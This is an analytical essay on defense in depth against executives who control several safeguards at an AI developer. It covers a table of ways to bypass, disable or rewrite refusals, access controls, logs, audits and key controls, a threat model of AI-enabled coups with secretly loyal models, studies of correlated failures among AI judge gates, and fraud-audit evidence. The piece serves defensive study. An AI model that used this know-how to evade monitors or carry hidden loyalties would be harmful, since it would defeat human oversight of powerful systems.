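# Defense in depth against insiders who control several safeguards

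## What changes when the adversary runs the safeguards?

Defense in depth is the practice of protecting a dangerous or valuable system with several layers of safeguards, so that harm requires all of them to fail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *defense-in-depth* defines the term as an information security strategy that integrates people, technology and operations to set up barriers across many layers of an organization. The best-known picture of the idea is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss-cheese model, in which each layer is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up.

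The Swiss cheese model suits accidents and thieves who have to find a line through holes that other people left, but it is less suited to a person who can cut new holes. The head of an organization may appoint the people who look after each safeguard, set their budgets and approve their changes. How well the safeguards stop a thief therefore doesn't show how well they protect against such a person. That protection matters most where a few people run a very powerful system, as in companies that develop advanced AI.

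### The five layers

An AI developer's most valuable possession is its model's weights, the large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model as they please. Five layers of safeguards commonly protect the model from misuse, though job titles and the division of labor differ between companies.

The developer writes a model spec, which describes how the model should behave, and trains the model to refuse requests that the spec forbids. The team that trains the model administers this safeguard and can usually also produce an unrestricted model (often called "helpful-only"), a version without trained refusals that researchers use for testing.

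Access controls determine who may use which system and for what. Most large companies manage them through an identity system, a shared service that identifies users and checks their permissions. A small group of administrators maintains this service using privileged accounts, which can change systems, permissions or records as well as use them.

Logs record who did what and when. A security or infrastructure team normally keeps the logs and decides which events to record and how long to retain them. In an audit, internal audit staff or outside firms later examine the logs, the procedures or the model and compare what happened with what should have happened.

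Hardware keys are small devices that hold a cryptographic secret. A developer can keep the weights encrypted until someone presents the key. Named people carry the keys, often under multi-party approval, which means a set number of people must approve an action or a set number of keys must be presented.

Refusals, access controls and hardware keys prevent misconduct directly, while logs and audits make it more likely that someone finds out. Logs and audits therefore protect only if that person is able and willing to act. This condition is easily met when a junior employee is at fault, because the finding goes up to a manager, but a finding about the manager's own misconduct may go straight to that manager.

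### Senior insiders and their reach

A senior insider is an executive or other trusted person with authority over the people or systems that run the safeguards. Such a person is best measured by administrative reach, which is the set of safeguards they can change, switch off or order others to change. Rank is a poor guide to this reach, since a database administrator with no subordinates may control many safeguards through privileged accounts. A chief executive may control even more by giving instructions, without ever having logged in to any of the systems.

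Saltzer and Schroeder discussed an early version of this problem in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They asked whether there was any way a user called O'Hara could get access to a certain file. Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara has permission, whether O'Hara may change the list of people with permission, whether O'Hara may change the rule about who may change that list, and so on. Inside a computer, this chain ends at some program or account, but in a company it continues through the administrator who owns that account, the administrator's manager, and whoever can dismiss the manager.

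The same paper uses the term "hierarchical control" for the arrangement that most companies end up with, in which each authorization is governed by another and together they form a tree with a root. The alternative is "self control", in which each authorization specifies who may change it and can, in principle, exclude the head of the company from that group.

Saltzer and Schroeder are also the usual source for two principles that discussions of insiders rely on. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Saltzer listed five design principles in a 1974 article on Multics, an early multi-user computer system, and the two men expanded it the following year into their tutorial, which listed eight. Least privilege means that every program and user works with only the privileges the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder explained that its main purpose was to limit the damage from an accident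 or error, and that it also left investigators of a misuse with fewer programs to examine. Applying the principle to a senior insider raises the awkward question of who decides what the job needs, because a chief executive can easily claim that running the company requires access to everything in it.

Separation of privilege is the idea that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" credits this observation to R. Needham in 1973. Different people or organizations can hold the two keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. The paper's examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

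Separation of duties applies much the same idea to work instead of locks. An organization divides a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. Bookkeepers had done this long before computers, but David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney brought it to the center of computer security in 1987, in a paper that compared military with commercial policy. Armies worry first about who can read a secret, while firms worry about whether their records are correct. Clark and Wilson treated dividing duties among employees as one of the main ways to keep records correct. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records that several professional and government bodies sponsored a workshop that October in response to the paper.

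Separation of duties is now routine, and appears as control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a standard catalogue of safeguards. The wording in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* includes a rule directly relevant to the five layers, that the people who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions. The stated aim is only to help reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion".

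Two clerks who agree to steal are colluding, and each runs the risk that the other will report the plan. A manager who gives each clerk a separate, innocent-looking instruction needs no such agreement. The clerks' duties remain divided, but the manager can still carry out the theft through them.

### Three ways for a layer to fail

An insider can defeat a safeguard layer by bypassing it, switching it off, or changing its rules to permit the harmful act. A bypassed layer keeps running under its old rules, but the act never reaches it. A layer that is switched off stops running, though this may be only for one person or one afternoon. A layer whose rules have been changed still runs as designed, but it lets the act through.

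| Layer | Bypassed | Switched off | Rules changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The user works with an unrestricted model | The training team releases a version without trained refusals | A new model spec permits the request |
| Access controls | The user acts through someone else's access | An administrator suspends the check | An administrator grants the permission |
| Logs | The act happens on a system that keeps no logs | The log team stops recording | The log team drops that kind of event from the list |
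| Audits | The act leaves nothing in the records that auditors read | Management cancels the audit | Management narrows what counts as a finding |
| Hardware keys | A copy of the weights exists outside the keys' protection | Management withdraws the requirement for keys | Management lowers the number of keys or names new keyholders |

The three failures are not always easy to separate. An administrator who grants a colleague a permission changes the rules of the access layer, and the colleague may then use that permission to bypass the logs. The distinction is still useful because the failures require different powers and leave different traces.

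Outsiders mostly have to bypass safeguards. They can switch a layer off or rewrite its rules only after they have taken over a privileged account, which is why intruders prize such accounts. A senior insider can do both from the start. Either can take the form of an authorized change, which is a change to a safeguard made through the proper channel by someone entitled to make it.

A bypass leaves a mismatch between the rule and the event, which a competent auditor looks for, and a disabled layer leaves a gap that is visible to anyone who expected a record there. A rule change may leave nothing unusual. The record shows an authorized person changing the rule, then another person doing something the new rule allows. To object, an auditor would have to argue that the rule should never have been changed, which is a policy dispute with the person who sets policy.

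Saltzer and Schroeder called a release or change of information "unauthorized" if it went against the wishes of the person who controls the information. They saw that the intruder might be an otherwise legitimate user and called this the biggest complication in a general-purpose system that people use remotely. Read literally, though, their definition rules out any breach by the person who controls the information. When that person is the adversary, one has to measure the harm against a standard that they did not write and cannot revise, such as a statute, a contract with a customer or a commitment to the public.

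### Why the question arises for AI

Most companies can live with a chief executive who can override the security team, because the worst result is usually fraud or a leak, which courts and shareholders deal with afterwards. In April 2025, the research institute Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The paper gives reasons to think that AI developers will be different from other companies.

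"AI-Enabled Coups" considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. It describes such systems as far beyond those available when it was written, but plausible within five or ten years. A small group, or even one person, could use them to seize control of a state, and the people most likely to try are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Three things raise the risk. A leader could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to them. A developer could build systems with secret loyalties, which behave normally in tests but later serve one person's interests. And a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves.

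Loyal AI staff are the development most directly relevant to safeguards. Leaders have always depended on other people, who can refuse. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that leaders who try to gather power this way normally have to offer justifications their supporters can rally behind. Similarly, a human who administers a safeguard layer may refuse to cooperate, whether or not anyone designed the layer with that in mind.

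Forethought names insiders as the most significant threat to security inside an AI project, "especially senior executives" who have, or could demand, permissions to use unrestricted models or to insert secret loyalties. Security must therefore be "robust to even the most senior insiders". The measures it recommends are largely the familiar layers: refusals, logging with later review, audits, strict access controls, separation of duties between development teams, and multi-party approval for access to unrestricted models. More radically, it suggests never training an unrestricted model. Even that would not remove the risk entirely, since technical staff fine-tune models (train them further on new data) all the time, and any fine-tuning could produce a model that departs from the spec.

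Forethought then concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these measures on the way to seizing power, which is in tension with the demand for robustness. It gives several reasons for building them anyway, some stronger than others. No single person can remove certain measures, such as government oversight or terms of service that the technology itself enforces. That is a solid point, although it supports safeguards outside the company more than extra layers inside it. It is also harder to find an excuse for removing measures that take little of researchers' time, but this would not much hinder a leader who needs no excuse. Forethought also expects that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they saw an easy opening, so even removable safeguards might prevent most attempts. If this conjecture about character is right, ordinary layers are very useful, but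 it gives no reason to think they would stop a determined leader. Lastly, because nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful people have reason to agree on protections now.

In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project gives its team's guesses for the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator. They range from 2% to 20%, and are higher if takeovers by a small group are included. These figures assume that AI systems themselves don't take over, so a reader who gives such a takeover an even chance would halve them, to between 1% and 10%. The team calls the figures guesses, and they aren't based on a model or a set of past cases. They also aren't independent support for Forethought, because the scenario draws heavily on Forethought's work.

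The AI Futures Project recommends that governments impose transparency on AI companies early. It wants tamper-proof oversight of all employees in place by the time AI systems can conceal their goals and shape their successors. Powerful models should follow the model spec inside the company as well as outside, so that no unrestricted model is available to help with a nefarious request. A footnote on what better security would have looked like applies least privilege to the chief executive, with more separation of duties and multi-party approval for access. The project would also like a monitoring system with many independent layers, so that no single human or AI understands all of it. This may not help much, since a chief executive can tell a layer's administrator to change it without understanding it.

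### A fictional developer

A small hypothetical company illustrates these points. It has trained a powerful model and protects it with all five layers. A training lead controls the refusals, an identity administrator controls access, and a log administrator keeps the logs. An auditor reads only those logs. Three keyholders each have a hardware key, and any two of them can together release the weights. The chief executive appoints all seven people but has no key or privileged account.

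On an organization chart, this arrangement looks sound. No employee controls two layers, the person who grants access does not keep the records, and two people must agree before the weights can be released. An outside thief or a disgruntled engineer would find it hard to get past these safeguards.

The auditor sees only what the log administrator has kept, so whoever controls the logs also controls what the audit can find. The audit, which is the fourth layer, therefore adds little once the logs, the third layer, are compromised. One person also appoints people to all seven jobs, and can replace a reluctant keyholder or training lead without needing access to any computer system. Both weaknesses affect how many people it takes to defeat the whole stack, and both undermine the assumption behind counting layers, which is that each layer fails independently.

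## How much protection do layers add when their failures are linked?

The usual argument for stacking safeguards relies on multiplying the layers' failure rates. If each layer stops most harmful attempts, very few should get past all of them. This works as long as a failure in one layer doesn't change the chance of failure in the next. When failures are linked, the multiplication can underestimate how many attempts get through by a factor of hundreds or thousands, and adding more layers of the same kind adds little protection.

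### The product rule

In Reason's Swiss-cheese model, each hole is a condition in which one protection fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the model to AI and quotes an overview that found defense in depth in "practically all safety-critical technological areas".

If the layers fail independently, the probability that they all fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities. Suppose that each of an AI developer's five layers (refusals, access controls, logs, audits and hardware keys) fails on 10% of harmful attempts. All five then fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001 of attempts, or once in 100,000. This argument appeals to engineers who don't trust any single safeguard, because layers that are unimpressive alone give a low failure rate together.

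Dung and Mai give a more extreme example. One safety technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk, while ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion. But if the ten techniques always fail together, the risk is 10%, ten times the risk with the single technique.

The chance that two layers both fail is always the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed. The product rule replaces this conditional probability with the second layer's ordinary failure rate. Organizations tend to know the ordinary rate because they test layers one at a time. To learn the conditional rate, they would have to measure how often the second layer fails on attempts that the first layer missed.

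The slices of cheese are also separate objects, whereas real safeguards often share a supplier, a budget and a manager.

### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers have worked on linked failures for decades, because a reactor's safety depends on redundant pumps, valves and diesel generators. Several of these may come from one manufacturer, and the same crew may maintain them all. The simplest tool for the problem is the beta-factor model, which splits a component's total failure probability Q into two parts:

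Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The beta-factor model divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and common-cause failures, in which one shared cause disables several components. Beta is the share of a component's failures that are common-cause. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handbook for its risk analysts, describes the model. The model assumes that a common-cause failure disables every component in the group, so it leaves out cases in which only some of them fail.

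For a stack of n layers, the chance that all of them fail is roughly ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ + βQ. In the example above, Q is 10%. If β is 0.1, all five layers fail separately on the same attempt about 0.0006% of the time, and they fail from a shared cause 1% of the time. The chance of joint failure is about 1%, a thousand times what it would be if the layers failed independently, even though only one in ten of each layer's failures comes from a shared cause.

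| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if beta is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

When failures are linked, the second layer adds a lot of protection, the third adds some, and later layers add almost none. Halving beta from 0.1 would halve the risk of the five-layer stack, but no number of extra layers could do so at the current beta.

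Plant operators' risk models have mostly replaced the beta factor with more detailed methods. The NRC's models use one called the alpha-factor model, which gives separate probabilities for the failure of exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. The beta factor remains useful where data are scarce or a simple approach is enough. Its all-or-nothing assumption fits an insider with administrative access to every layer, but many insiders can reach only three or four layers out of five.

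Engineers look for common causes of failure by asking what the components share. The American standard for plant risk models lists service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. A company's safeguards can similarly share a cloud provider, an identity system or a boss.

Using different kinds of equipment makes linked failures less likely but doesn't rule them out. In 1998, packing failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant. The two kinds of pump had different power sources but similar parts. The NRC found no comparable event affecting diverse pumps between 2006 and 2020. Because there is so little data, it advises analysts to treat such shared parts as a source of uncertainty rather than model them explicitly. That is reasonable for pumps, but the final risk figure may then omit a link that is too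 rare to estimate.

Separation seems to help more. A preliminary NRC review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. For now, the NRC therefore tells analysts to multiply the usual common-cause parameters by 0.1 when the components are in different units. This is some evidence that separating safeguards weakens the link between their failures, but it may not apply when one insider controls several safeguards and wants them all to fail.

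### One person with four layers

The same example can include a senior insider. Suppose that 98% of harmful attempts come from people who control none of the five layers, and 2% come from an executive who controls four of them. The four layers always fail against the executive, while the fifth still fails 10% of the time. Joint failure is then:

0.98 × 0.00001 + 0.02 × 0.1 ≈ 0.002

About 0.2% of attempts now succeed, roughly 200 times the rate if the layers failed independently. The executive makes only one in fifty of the attempts but more than 99% of the successful ones. No equipment has broken, and the layers still fail independently against everyone else.

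The result depends heavily on how many layers the executive can reach:

| Layers the executive controls | Joint failure over all attempts | Multiple of the independent figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.0012% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.003% | 3 |
| 3 | 0.021% | 21 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 201 |
| 5 | 2% | 2,001 |

An executive who controls one of the five layers adds little risk, because four others remain. The risk then climbs steeply, with each controlled layer after the second multiplying it by about seven to ten. If the executive controls four layers, adding a sixth outside the executive's control would cut the chance of joint failure from 0.2% to about 0.02%, while adding one under the executive's control would leave it at 0.2%. Making the four controlled layers more accurate would stop more outsiders but leave the total chance of joint failure almost unchanged.

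The 2% is an assumption, and senior insiders could account for a much smaller share of harmful attempts. But even if only one attempt in 10,000 came from an executive who controlled four layers, that executive would still succeed about as often as everyone else combined.

The assumption about the fifth layer is probably optimistic. A company that measured a 10% failure rate most likely measured it on attempts by ordinary users. An executive may know what the layer checks, can choose when to act, and may have influence over the person who runs it.

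### How often do separate safeguards fail together?

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested the independence assumption in software. It used 27 programs produced by N-version programming, in which several people write a program separately from the same specification so that one version's mistake will not appear in the others. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem (2026) recounts this result in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* and explains that people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places.

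Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had given a theoretical reason to expect this a year earlier. Some inputs are difficult for everyone, so programs can fail together without their programmers ever having met. Ghanem writes the effect for two roles, a builder that introduces flaws and a checker that misses them. Let b be the chance that the builder makes a flaw in a given situation, and t the chance that the checker misses it. The chance that a flaw escapes both, averaged over all situations, is:

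E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The first term is the product rule. The second is the covariance, which is positive when the situations that trouble the builder also tend to trouble the checker. If one case in ten is hard, and two safeguards each miss 5% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones, each misses 10% overall. The product rule therefore predicts that both will miss 1% of cases. Even if the safeguards fail independently within each group, the true figure is 3.25%, because almost all the joint misses come from the hard cases.

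An executive who controls four layers also links their failures, because that person's attempts are hard for all four to stop. Tests that use only attempts by ordinary employees would include no such cases, and could correctly show that the layers fail independently for those employees.

Ghanem argues that organizational separation is not enough to establish independence. The engineering standard IEEE 1012 treats a reviewer as independent when it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two organizations could meet all three conditions and still share blind spots because they license the same AI model. Ghanem reports no new experiment, and the claim that AI systems will fail together across building, defending and testing remains a hypothesis. But he cites two 2026 preprints that repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents and found substantial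 common failure.

Dung and Mai look for shared weaknesses in alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as intended. They compare seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a system that pretends to be aligned during training. The techniques that are easy to adopt have very similar weaknesses. One is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI rates a model's answers and training favors the better ones. Another is weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Both are vulnerable to the same six of the seven conditions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method in which people rate the answers, is vulnerable to five of those six.

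Other combinations appear to share fewer weaknesses. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai find only one weakness common to both, which is that a model may generalize from its training in dangerous ways. They call their analysis exploratory, and it relies on their reading of the literature rather than on measured failure rates. It is useful mainly as a warning against counting each technique as a separate layer.

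The count is even lower against an insider. These techniques all shape the model itself, and a person entitled to use an unrestricted model bypasses any refusals they produce, however many techniques are combined. One of the seven conditions is also a low willingness to accept the extra burden of safety, and in a company the leader usually makes that decision.

Yang (2026) measured this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, which studies gates that check each action before an AI agent carries it out. Such agents can run commands and change files. Yang used 1,119 actions, 560 of them harmful enough that a gate should block them. One gate was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the action's text. The other four were AI judges, which are language models that read the action and give a verdict.

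Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. The product rule predicts that both would miss 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, or 29 of the 560. Pairing one of these judges with the rule layer worked much better, even though the rule layer alone missed 13.4%. That pair missed only seven actions, or 1.3%, close to the predicted rate of about 1.4%.

Yang converts these results into a number of equivalent layers, meaning how many independent layers of the same average quality would produce the joint miss rate. For the two judges this is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of a layer. Every pair of judges scored between 1.2 and 1.6, and every pairing of the rules with a judge scored between 1.8 and 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference. When Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, its pairs with the other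 judges scored between 1.3 and 1.4.

A single gate's accuracy was a poor predictor of how much protection it added to the stack. An extra pack of rules for cloud systems reduced the rule layer's own miss rate by about a fifth, but it caught nothing that any stack of three judges had let through, because the judges already caught almost everything the new rules did. A company could report this as a clear improvement in one safeguard even though its stack was no safer.

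The good result for rules and judges has limits. Yang's formal tests of independence failed, and Yang concludes that "independence was not established", only that the data showed no detectable link. On a set of cloud and infrastructure actions that the rules did not cover well, the rule layer missed 52.9%, so its independence added little protection there. On a collection from another research team, where every gate missed most of the harmful actions, pairs that included the rules were only about halfway between complete linkage and independence. The figures above also count "send this to a human" as a catch, which assumes that a human is there to respond, and the study had no data on such reviewers.

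Rules and judges fail separately in Yang's data because they work in different ways. But a single administrator who could edit both the rules and the judge's instructions could make both fail together. Nobody in the study tried this, and no adversary adapted to the gates.

### Holes that someone chooses

Accidents encounter gaps in the safeguards at random. A worn bearing, for example, can fail whether or not the backup pump is in service. For accidents, the average chance of joint failure is therefore the right number to know, and engineers can estimate it from past failures.

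An adversary who knows which actions get past the layers can succeed far more often than the average attempt. Suppose that of 100,000 possible harmful actions, one gets past all five layers every time and the rest never do. Random attempts succeed once in 100,000, as the product rule predicts for independent layers, but a person who knows which action works succeeds on the first try. The seven harmful actions that passed both the rules and the judge in Yang's study are a small real example. They were 1.3% of the harmful actions, but anyone who knew which seven they were would have had a far better chance of success.

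Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches, and may also be able to mislead the judges through the action's text. A measured value near two layers therefore offers no assurance against an attack aimed at what both gates miss. An earlier study of a seven-layer defense against jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to ignore its refusals) did use an adaptive adversary, and it found that layers tended to fail together in all fifteen pairs it could measure. Yang notes that every layer in that study depended on the same underlying model, so the adversary may not be the main reason for the linked failures.

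An outsider has to find the holes in the layers by trial and error, and each trial may raise an alarm. A senior insider may be entitled to read the test reports that describe those holes. The insider has this advantage before changing anything, even against layers they don't control.

An insider can also create weaknesses in the layers. The 10% failure rate in the example applies to a layer as it was when tested. After an authorized change, the layer may let one particular act through every time, and the old rate no longer applies. Beta is also hard to estimate from past data. The NRC can estimate common-cause failures because it has records of hundreds of events and because pumps keep failing in much the same ways. Nobody has a comparable record for senior insiders, and such a record would only show what worked against past safeguards. If a company strengthened the layer that its last dishonest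 executive defeated, the next one would choose a different layer.

A human adversary is easier to deal with than an accident in one respect, because a person can be deterred. People who expect to be caught often decide not to attack, so extra layers may reduce the number of attempts, which the product rule treats as fixed. This benefit depends on the insider believing that at least one layer will report the attempt to someone who can act on it. A layer that the insider can quietly switch off does little to deter them, although switching it off may involve another employee who could remember it later.

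### More guards, less security?

All of these calculations assume that an extra layer never reduces protection. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, questioned that assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). According to Stanford's summary of the paper, US nuclear facilities rushed to deploy more security forces after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and experts testifying to Congress called for more guards and patrols. Sagan responded that more guards may produce less security.

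Sagan's argument rests on common-cause failure, shirking and overconfidence. Among guards, the worst common cause is a guard who works for the enemy. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to let a thief in, a force of 50 has about a 5% chance of containing at least one such guard, and a force of 100 has about a 9.5% chance. Shirking occurs when each guard watches less carefully because others are watching too. An overconfident organization may take greater risks because it believes the extra guards have made it safer.

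Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, used a computer simulation to test how adding guards affects a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's mechanisms: common-cause failure could make the system less secure overall, and shirking made it less efficient and worsened the effect of common-cause failure. Overconfidence did not make the system backfire. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but because it took its mechanisms from Sagan, it cannot show how often real guard forces behave this way.

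In a reply published the same year, *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Matthew Bunn of Harvard accepted that guards do not behave like independent pieces of equipment and suggested further ways in which adding them could do harm. A larger force might, for example, weaken the guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. He cited interviews with guards as some evidence that such effects had already appeared at a few American plants after the NRC ordered tighter security. But he denied that this shows extra guards to be useless. In his view, Sagan had shown that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, but had not settled whether more guards would bring a substantial benefit.

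In *Redundancy and nuclear security* (2004), the risk analyst George Apostolakis thought that redundancy as Sagan discussed it had little relevance to nuclear security, and recommended an approach based on assessing the risks of a terrorist attack.

Bunn's conclusion seems the most reasonable, since Sagan described ways added protection could backfire but never measured how often it does. The exchange also suggests checking whether each person a new safeguard adds could cause harm alone or could only block it. One corrupt guard with a key can let a thief in however many honest colleagues there are, but if a second keyholder must consent, one honest person is enough to stop the theft. AI companies add both kinds of people when they add layers. A new monitoring system whose administrators can read and alter every machine gives several more people the means to cause harm, and may lead the log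 team to pay less attention. A new reviewer who can block a release of the weights but cannot release them alone adds an obstacle, provided the executive cannot replace the reviewer.

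## What happened when executives overrode financial controls?

The executive who controlled four of five layers was hypothetical, but accountants have dealt with real ones for decades. Companies protect their money and accounts with safeguards much like an AI developer's. Staff need permission to record a payment, a second person approves it, a ledger keeps the history, and internal and outside auditors check the results. The chief executive and the finance chief have authority over most of the people who do this work. When managers abuse that authority to set aside controls that are effective against everyone else, auditors call it management override.

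### Why auditors always assume the risk

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its fraud standard, *AS 2401*, explains that managers have a unique ability to commit fraud because they can often manipulate accounting records, directly or through others. They may order employees to carry out the fraud or ask them to help. The controls they override may otherwise appear to work well.

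Executive override is hard to detect by testing controls. An auditor could confirm that a second person approved each of a hundred ordinary payments and still miss the one entry that the finance chief told both the preparer and the approver to let through.

Many other countries use the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Announcing the revision, the IAASB (2025) cited global scrutiny of the auditor's role in detecting fraud. Auditors normally do less work where they judge the risk to be lower, but the revised standard requires them to test for override even then. They must treat override as a risk of material fraud in every audit, whatever they think of the managers, because managers can override controls in unpredictable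 ways.

Another good reason for a fixed rule is that auditors judge managers partly by what the managers say and which documents they provide. If auditors could skip these tests when managers seemed honest, managers who lied convincingly could avoid the tests.

Both standards require three kinds of test. The first covers journal entries, the individual records in a company's ledger. Auditors must test a selection of these entries and other adjustments to the accounts, paying particular attention to the end of the reporting period. Typical signs of a fraudulent entry, according to the PCAOB, include a rarely used account, a preparer who doesn't normally make entries, little or no explanation, and a round number. Under the international standard, auditors must also get evidence that they have the complete set of entries. Otherwise, managers could decide which entries the auditors see.

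Auditors must also review accounting estimates, such as how much of the money customers owe will never be paid. They compare earlier estimates with what happened. One wrong estimate means little, but a series of errors that all increase reported profit suggests managers are biasing the figures.

Finally, auditors must examine significant transactions that are unusual for the company. The PCAOB tells them to check whether each one has a real business purpose, whether it received the approval that company policy requires, and whether the other parties are able to pay. Approval alone would be weak evidence, since the person who approved the transaction may be committing the fraud.

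These tests are useful against a senior insider because they examine the accounts directly instead of relying on the company's controls. The international standard also requires auditors to vary their procedures unpredictably, which helps against managers who know from many past audits what auditors usually check.

The PCAOB acknowledges that audits rarely involve checking whether documents are authentic and that auditors aren't trained to do it. It also notes that several employees may give the same false explanation, and that an outsider working with the managers may send the auditor a false confirmation.

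An auditor who finds evidence of fraud by senior managers must report it directly to the audit committee, a group of board members who oversee the accounts. The IAASB has a similar rule, but it makes an exception for companies where everyone on the governing body is also a manager. At such a company, the auditor can't report the fraud to anyone above the managers without going outside the company.

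### How often are leaders involved?

The best evidence on accounting fraud by American executives comes from *Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, a study sponsored by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which five accounting and finance associations set up to improve financial reporting. Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2010) collected every case of alleged accounting fraud in enforcement releases that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued from 1998 to 2007. They read 1,759 releases, found 347 companies that the SEC accused of violating the main antifraud laws, and compared them with similar companies that faced no such accusation.

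The SEC named the chief executive in 72% of the cases and the finance chief in 65%. It named at least one of them in 89%, up from 83% in an earlier study covering 1987 to 1997. It therefore named both in about 48%. In those alleged frauds, dividing control of the accounts between the two executives may have given little protection.

The median misstatement or theft was about $12 million, and the median fraud lasted two years. Outside auditors had approved the last fraudulent accounts at virtually all the companies. About a quarter of the companies changed auditors during the fraud or just before it, compared with 12% of the similar companies. The study doesn't establish why they changed, but managers who can replace an auditor have some control over that safeguard too.

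The 89% is the share of alleged frauds that involved a leader, so it doesn't measure how likely a leader is to commit fraud. Most public companies never appear in such releases. The SEC has limited resources and may prefer cases it expects to win, and most of the accused neither admitted nor denied guilt. "Named" also covers any level of involvement. Even so, the share is high enough that a company would be unwise to design its accounting controls to guard only against junior staff.

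The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) covers a wider range of offenses, including theft, bribery and false accounts. For ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), investigators around the world described 2,402 cases. Junior staff can cause enormous losses, as some rogue traders have, but the typical loss rises steeply with rank:

| Main perpetrator | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time before detection |
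|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

Losses also rose with the number of people involved. The median loss was $55,000 for one perpetrator, $125,000 for two, and $324,000 for three or more. Almost half of all cases involved at least two people. ACFE suggests that people who work together can get past controls more easily, as one would expect if those controls depend on separation of duties. But the link could also arise because large thefts need more people. The figures cover people acting together, so an executive who gave innocent-looking orders to several clerks would presumably count as a single perpetrator.

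The sample also probably underrepresents small frauds, because ACFE asked each investigator for the largest case they had completed between January 2024 and September 2025. Only 2,402 of the 10,276 responses were usable. Undiscovered frauds are missing, and these may include the most successful ones by executives. The measure of loss also exaggerates the difference in losses between ranks. In cases of falsified financial statements, ACFE counts the whole misstatement as the loss, and such cases made up 20% of the cases in upper management but only 3% of those in operations.

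Investigators named override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of cases. This is not the rate of management override, because the figure was about a fifth at every rank and evidently includes ordinary employees who ignored a rule. Investigators blamed a poor example from the top in 20% of executives' cases, a larger share than at other ranks. Executives were also less likely to lose their jobs. Companies dismissed 52% of them, compared with 75% of employees, and gave no punishment to 12%, compared with 2% of employees. Some executives may influence the disciplinary process, just as they influence the controls.

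### WorldCom

WorldCom was one of the largest American telephone companies. Its biggest expense was line costs, the fees it paid to carry calls and data over networks. Channel Futures' *WorldCom Execs Concealed Glut, Investigators Say* reports that line costs made up about half of all expenses and that executives put immense pressure on staff to reduce them. In July 2000, an employee emailed two executives to suggest capitalizing the cost of unused network capacity. Capitalizing a cost means recording it as an asset and spreading the expense over several years, which raises profit in the short term.

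WorldCom later did this on a huge scale, although the fees were ordinary running costs. The board's special committee's *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) divided the fraud into understated line costs and exaggerated revenues. Scott Sullivan, the finance chief, directed the accounting staff, some of whom posted the false entries on instruction.

On paper, WorldCom had at least four layers of financial control. Accounting staff could refuse to post entries that lacked supporting documents, internal auditors could examine the ledger, the outside auditor Arthur Andersen could test the accounts, and the board's audit committee could question all of them.

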